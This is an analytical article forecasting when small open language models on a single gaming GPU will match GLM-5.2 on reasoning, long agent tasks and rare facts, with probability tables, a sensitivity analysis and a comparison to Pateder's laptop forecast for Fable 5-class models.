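Let C(t) be the chance of a match within t months if small models keep improving as they have, and s(t) the probability that they do keep improving for that long. If progress stops, it will stop on average about halfway through the period, and the chance of a match then stays roughly where it was at that point. The forecast is

P(t) = s(t) × C(t) + (1 − s(t)) × C(t/2)

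For C(t), the lag rule gets two thirds of the weight and the size trend one third, because the lag rule correctly predicted when small models would match GPT-5, while the size trend depends on a doubtful starting size. The size trend here starts at 200 billion parameters and halves every 5 months. Its typical error, from Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula, is a factor of 3 after one year, 4.2 after 18 months and 5.7 after two years.

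For s(t), the data cover about three and a half years and contain no clear halt. A common rule for events that have not happened yet is to divide half an event by the number of years observed, which gives 14% a year. Rounding this up to 15% a year gives a probability of a break of 15% within one year, 22% within 18 months and 28% within two years. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba has released the model's parameters after previously keeping its most capable models to itself. This gives developers of small models another strong teacher, which would support a lower figure. The chip shortage would support a higher one.

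| General reasoning on unpublished tests | July 2027 | End of 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match, from the lag alone | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Chance of a match, from the size trend alone | 42% | 66% | 80% |
| C(t), weighted two to one | 60% | 84% | 93% |
| s(t), weight on the trend | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| C(t/2), chance if progress stops | 23% | 41% | 60% |
| P(t), the forecast | 54% | 75% | 84% |

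For the end of 2027, the sum is 0.78 × 84% + 0.22 × 41%, or about 75%.

The weight on the trend falls from 85% in the first year to 72% in the second, but the chance of a match rises because a match needs only one good model and the second year brings more attempts. More attempts don't improve a forecast of an exact quantity. A prediction of how many parameters GLM-5.2's abilities will require in July 2028 is much less reliable than the same prediction for July 2027, because the typical error almost doubles and a break in the trend becomes more likely.

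### Rare facts and long agent tasks

For rare facts, the trend since 2023 is nearly flat. On Li's fitted line, a typical model with 30 billion parameters answers about 48% of the questions, and a match requires 68%. Two more years of progress at the measured rate would add 3 points, or 8 at the top of the interval. A match would require a developer to deliberately fill a small model with obscure facts, and few customers would pay for that. The chance of a match seems to be about 2% after one year and 5% after two.

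Long agent tasks are harder to forecast because there is so little data. AISI's cyber tests give a rough correction. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short tasks and seven months behind on simulated networks, so the lag was three months longer, or 1.75 times as long, on the longer tasks. Adding three months to the lag of about 12 months on unpublished tests gives 15 months, and multiplying it by 1.75 gives 21. With 18 months as the central estimate, a match would come around September 2027, 14 months after the talk. The standard deviation should be larger here, say nine months.

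The same formula for a break then gives 38%, 59% and 74% for the three dates. A small model might also manage the tasks on a server but be unable to keep enough text in the card's memory. Assuming an 85% chance that the text fits lowers the figures to 32%, 50% and 63%.

The probabilities below are illustrative and do not appear in any published forecast. They follow from the assumptions above and are rounded to the nearest 5%, except those for rare facts.

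| A model on one RTX 5090 matches GLM-5.2 on | July 2027 | End of 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mostly public index of August 2026 | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |
| General reasoning, unpublished tests | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| Long agent tasks, unpublished tests | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Rare facts, without search | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Osman calls his forecast conservative, and it is if "GLM-5.2 class" means a score on a public index, where a small model took only weeks to come within a point of GLM-5.2. If it means that a model running on the card can do the same long jobs as GLM-5.2, there is about an even chance of that happening by his date.

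### Which assumption matters most?

The choice of test changes the answer more than any numerical input does, moving the probability for the end of 2027 from 3% to over 95%. For general reasoning alone, the 75% estimate changes with the numerical inputs as follows.

| Input | Value used | Alternative values | Resulting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on unpublished tests | about 12 months | 6 months shorter or longer | 83% or 57% |
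| Weight on the lag | two thirds | all or none | 84% or 57% |
| Starting size | 200 billion | 744 billion | 64% |
| Yearly chance of a break | 15% | 5% or 30% | 81% or 66% |
| Halving time | 5 months | 3.5 or 7 months | 82% or 69% |

The halving time matters less than the debate over it suggests, but only because the forecast depends mostly on the lag. A forecaster who ignored the lag, started from 744 billion parameters and kept the 5-month halving time would arrive at 24%, and would also have been very surprised by Qwen3.8 27B.

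### A longer forecast: Fable 5 on a cheap laptop

In June 2026, Saagar Pateder predicted in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that an open model at the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month, would run in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. An ordinary MacBook Air has that much memory. Pateder assumes that open models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks, then estimates how much longer the same ability takes to reach smaller machines.

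Pateder's dates refer to benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months. He published his data and code. He argues that a smarter model helps little with most everyday questions, so small models can become good enough for many purposes well before they match frontier models.

The calculation used for Osman's forecast also works for his, but most of the inputs are worse. Suppose the laptop's other software and the record of the text leave 9 GB for parameters, enough for about 15 billion. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size, so the table covers two possible sizes, one trillion and ten trillion parameters.

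| | Osman | Pateder |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 18 months | about 31 months |
| Size of the large model | 744 billion, published | unknown |
| Size of the small model | about 30 billion | about 15 billion |
| Slowest halving time that meets the date | 3.9 months | 5.1 months from one trillion, 3.3 from ten trillion |
| Typical error of the size trend | a factor of 4 | a factor of 8 |
| Chance that the trend lasts, at 15% a year | 78% | 66% |

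The size calculation is almost useless for judging Pateder's forecast, because the required pace could be slower than the central estimate or faster than the Densing Law, depending on the unknown starting point. The lag supports the forecast better. If a model that runs on a gaming card matches Fable 5 on unpublished tests after about a year, and halving the size once more takes five months, a 15-billion-parameter model would do so around the end of 2027, more than a year before Pateder's date.

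He may need it, because nobody has tested a lag or a halving time over 31 months for small models. A model with 15 billion parameters is also closer to whatever minimum size strong general ability requires, if there is one. And by 2029 the tests used on Fable 5 in 2026 will probably be saturated or retired, so somebody would have to run Fable 5 on new ones, assuming Anthropic still offers it.

Pateder considers his estimate conservative because it leaves out improvements in laptops. Counting improvements in memory would add little, at least judging by high-end laptops. Hugging Face points out that the MacBook Pro's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB through three generations of chips, from late 2023 to 2026.

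### What to watch over the next six months

Several results could change these probabilities before the spring of 2027:

- **GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B on the same unpublished tests.** This is the most informative comparison, and testers could run it today. If the small model reaches 95% of GLM-5.2's score at 4 bits, general reasoning is already settled. If it reaches only two thirds, the lag is probably at least six months longer than assumed, and the estimate for the end of 2027 should fall to about 57%.
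- **The next models of 25 to 40 billion parameters from Alibaba and Google.** A higher score at the same answer length would be real progress for a gaming card. A higher score that comes only from longer answers would help much less, because the record of the text has to fit into the remaining 14 GB.
- **Success rates by length of task.** If new small models improve on AA-Briefcase as fast as on short problems, the forecast for long tasks should move up towards the one for general reasoning.
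- **Li's test on new small models.** A score above 60% from a model with at most 40 billion parameters would be well above the fitted line and would justify a much higher forecast for rare facts.
- **Fewer open releases.** If Alibaba or Google stopped publishing small models, or the lag between closed and open models grew to a year, the yearly chance of a break should rise to perhaps 30%. That would lower the estimate for general reasoning at the end of 2027 to 66%.
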